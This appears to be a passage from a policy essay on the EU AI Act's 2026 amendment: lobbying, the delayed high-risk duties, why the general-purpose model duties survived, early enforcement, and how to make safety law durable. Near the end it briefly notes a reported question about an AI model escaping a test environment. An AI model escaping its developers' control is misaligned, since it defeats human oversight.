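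Doubt about a start date can also stop firms from preparing. Suppose a firm can prepare for a law early for €2 million or at the last minute for €3 million. If lawmakers postpone and soften the law, a firm that has waited spends only €1 million. Waiting therefore saves €1 million if the law changes and costs an extra €1 million if it does not, so the firm waits whenever it thinks a change is more likely than not. If most firms wait, they can truthfully tell lawmakers that industry is not ready. European companies faced this choice for the eight months between the Commission's proposal and the final law.

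### Who lobbied and what they obtained

Technology companies spend €151 million a year on lobbying EU institutions, up from €113 million in 2023, according to an analysis of the EU's transparency register reported in Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules*. Meta spends the most, more than €10 million. In *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (2026), the two campaign groups behind the analysis, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, compared the industry's written requests with the Commission's omnibus proposal. They also counted 38 meetings between Meta and far-right members of the European Parliament in the current term, compared with one in the previous term, and found that the omnibus was a priority in these meetings.

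The campaign groups' comparison, published in January 2026, does not cover what Parliament and the governments did afterwards, so the table adds the final law. DigitalEurope is a trade association whose members include the largest technology companies.

| Request | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Pause the whole Act (Meta) | Delay high-risk duties only | Delay high-risk duties only |
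| Delay high-risk duties until at least 12 months after standards appear (DigitalEurope) | Start depends on standards, with latest dates | Fixed dates |
| Abolish registration of AI systems (DigitalEurope) | Abolish it for systems that makers exempt from the high-risk rules | Keep it, with less information required |
| Let developers use sensitive personal data to correct bias in any AI system (Google) | Allow it | Allow it where strictly necessary |

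The change to registration was potentially the most damaging. A company that sells AI for a high-risk purpose can decide for itself that its product poses no significant risk, and so escape most of the duties. Without the register, the public would not know it had done so. More than 130 civil society organisations and trade unions opposed the wider digital package, according to Transparency International EU's *Call to withdraw European Parliament’s Digital Omnibus rapporteur appointment*, so the public coalition had not completely dispersed. Lawmakers kept the register.

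The similarity between requests and proposals is suggestive of capture, but the Commission may have found some of the arguments persuasive on their merits. Carpenter and Moss require more evidence than similarity alone to show capture.

### Late standards, competitiveness and American pressure

The official reason for the delay is that the technical standards were not ready. The Commission asked two European standards bodies for them in May 2023. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service has kept up to date. Many countries had also been slow to set up authorities to enforce the rules. Officials might well have proposed some delay even if nobody had lobbied them.

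The amendment also made changes that late standards do not explain. The EU will now regulate AI in machinery through machinery law instead of directly through the Act. Companies that had to ensure their staff understood AI now only have to take measures to support that understanding. Companies' employees also do much of the work of writing standards, so the industry that asked for more time was partly responsible for the delay, though this does not show that anyone worked slowly on purpose.

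European leaders also feared falling behind economically. Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, wrote an influential report on the subject in 2024, and in September 2025 he called for a pause to the next stage of the high-risk rules. He was not running for office, so electoral self-interest does not explain his view. But politicians who thought the rules were holding Europe back would probably have rewritten them. The legal scholar Raposo, who believes the Act regulates too much, complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes were "more cosmetic than real". Politicians who wanted credit for cutting red tape, without blame for removing a protection, would have made much the same changes.

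American pressure was probably at most a secondary cause of the delay to the high-risk rules. Vice President JD Vance criticised European regulation at a summit in Paris in February 2025, and that August Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he disliked. But such pressure should have weakened the duties on general-purpose models first, because most of the leading developers are American, and those duties survived. They did so even though the US government had objected to the draft code of practice for these models in April 2025.

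### Why the duties on general-purpose models survived

A simple application of Olson's logic predicts the opposite outcome. Frontier developers are few and rich, so they should have found it easier to organise and win relief than the thousands of companies that sell or use high-risk systems.

The developers may not have wanted relief very much, since most of the leading ones had signed the code and begun to follow it by the time of the omnibus. Repeal would have saved them little and might have helped a competitor that had done less to comply.

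European politicians also lose few votes by regulating companies in California, just as Illinois lawmakers could require audits mostly at other states' expense. The high-risk duties, however, would fall on manufacturers, banks and employers in every member state. Machinery makers, which employ many people in Germany and Italy, got the clearest exemption.

Officials in Brussels had a stake too. The Commission's AI Office enforces the rules on general-purpose models. National authorities were to enforce most of the high-risk rules, but some of those authorities did not yet exist. The amendment widened the AI Office's powers to cover more of the products that companies build on their own models. Niskanen would have expected the Commission to propose this.

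These explanations fit the facts, but they were made after the event. Patashnik and Zelizer came closer to a prediction in 2013, when they argued that a law whose benefits arrive late has trouble building support. The high-risk duties fit this well. They also thought that laws passed by slim margins were less secure, but the AI Act's wide margin in Parliament, 523 votes to 46, did not protect its timetable.

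The amendment also added bans on AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Lawmakers were working on the amendment when xAI's chatbot Grok caused an outcry in early 2026 by producing sexualised images of women and children. Identifiable victims helped strengthen the law, as they had with California's rules on chatbots.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models by restricting access to a model and fining its developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with a turnover of $10 billion could be fined up to $300 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation under California's SB 53.

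The Commission has started cautiously. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In September a spokesman declared the Act "fully enforced" and mentioned that the Commission could even recall models (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In late November the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had and which ones affected the EU (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

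The investigation may run into a gap in the Act, which mainly regulates models that companies have put on the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test environment, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree. Uuk also describes an open letter in which safety groups and researchers warn that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves.

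A law can avoid repeal and still achieve little if nobody enforces it. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act left American regulators to write hundreds of detailed rules. Patashnik and Zelizer report that the regulators had missed 61 per cent of the 280 deadlines that had passed by September 2013. Banks were lobbying over the details, and Republicans in Congress had refused to increase the agencies' budgets by much. The banks seemed to prefer a weakened law to repeal, because some government oversight gave them cover.

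### Designing a safety law to last

Duties that start early are more likely to survive. The AI Act's first bans took effect six months after the Act itself and the duties on general-purpose models after twelve, and both survived. The high-risk duties, which were due to start after 24 or 36 months, were postponed. Their difficulty also played a part, since lawmakers had deliberately allowed more time for the hardest tasks. But lawmakers could have started with something easy, such as requiring each company to register its high-risk systems and appoint someone responsible for them. Companies would then have had staff working on compliance before the campaign for a delay began.

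A fixed date also needs a fallback in case the standards are late. The dates set in 2024 were fixed, but companies could not easily comply without standards, and nobody faced consequences for finishing the standards late. The Act allows the Commission to write its own technical specifications in some circumstances. If those specifications applied automatically whenever the standards were late, companies that preferred to write the details themselves would have a reason to finish on time.

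Legislators could also reward firms that prepare early. A company that was ready for August 2026 has spent money that its slower competitors have kept. If early compliance had given it an advantage in bidding for public contracts, the company would have had a reason to oppose the delay.

Outside assessors would defend a law that gave them work, but the AI Act gives them fairly little. Companies assess their own systems in fields such as hiring and credit, and outside assessment is mainly for biometric systems and certain regulated products. Annual audits like those in Illinois would create a stronger group of supporters. But the auditors would defend useless paperwork as readily as useful inspections, and would resist any reform that made audits cheaper.

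Protected funding gives an agency limited defense against a hostile legislature. The Dodd-Frank Act funded the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau through the Federal Reserve so that Congress could not cut its funding in annual budgets. In 2025 Congress nearly halved the amount the bureau could draw, and the Trump administration tried to stop most of its work. The EU's AI Office has less protection, because the 2026 amendment calls for adequate staff and money but leaves the amounts to the ordinary budget.

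A law that is hard to weaken may also be hard to correct, which is a problem in a field that changes as fast as AI. Lawmakers can reduce this risk by putting the start dates, the regulator's powers and the duty to assess risks in the statute, and letting the regulator update the technical tests. Companies will then lobby over the tests, so the regulator should have to publish each change and the reasons for it.
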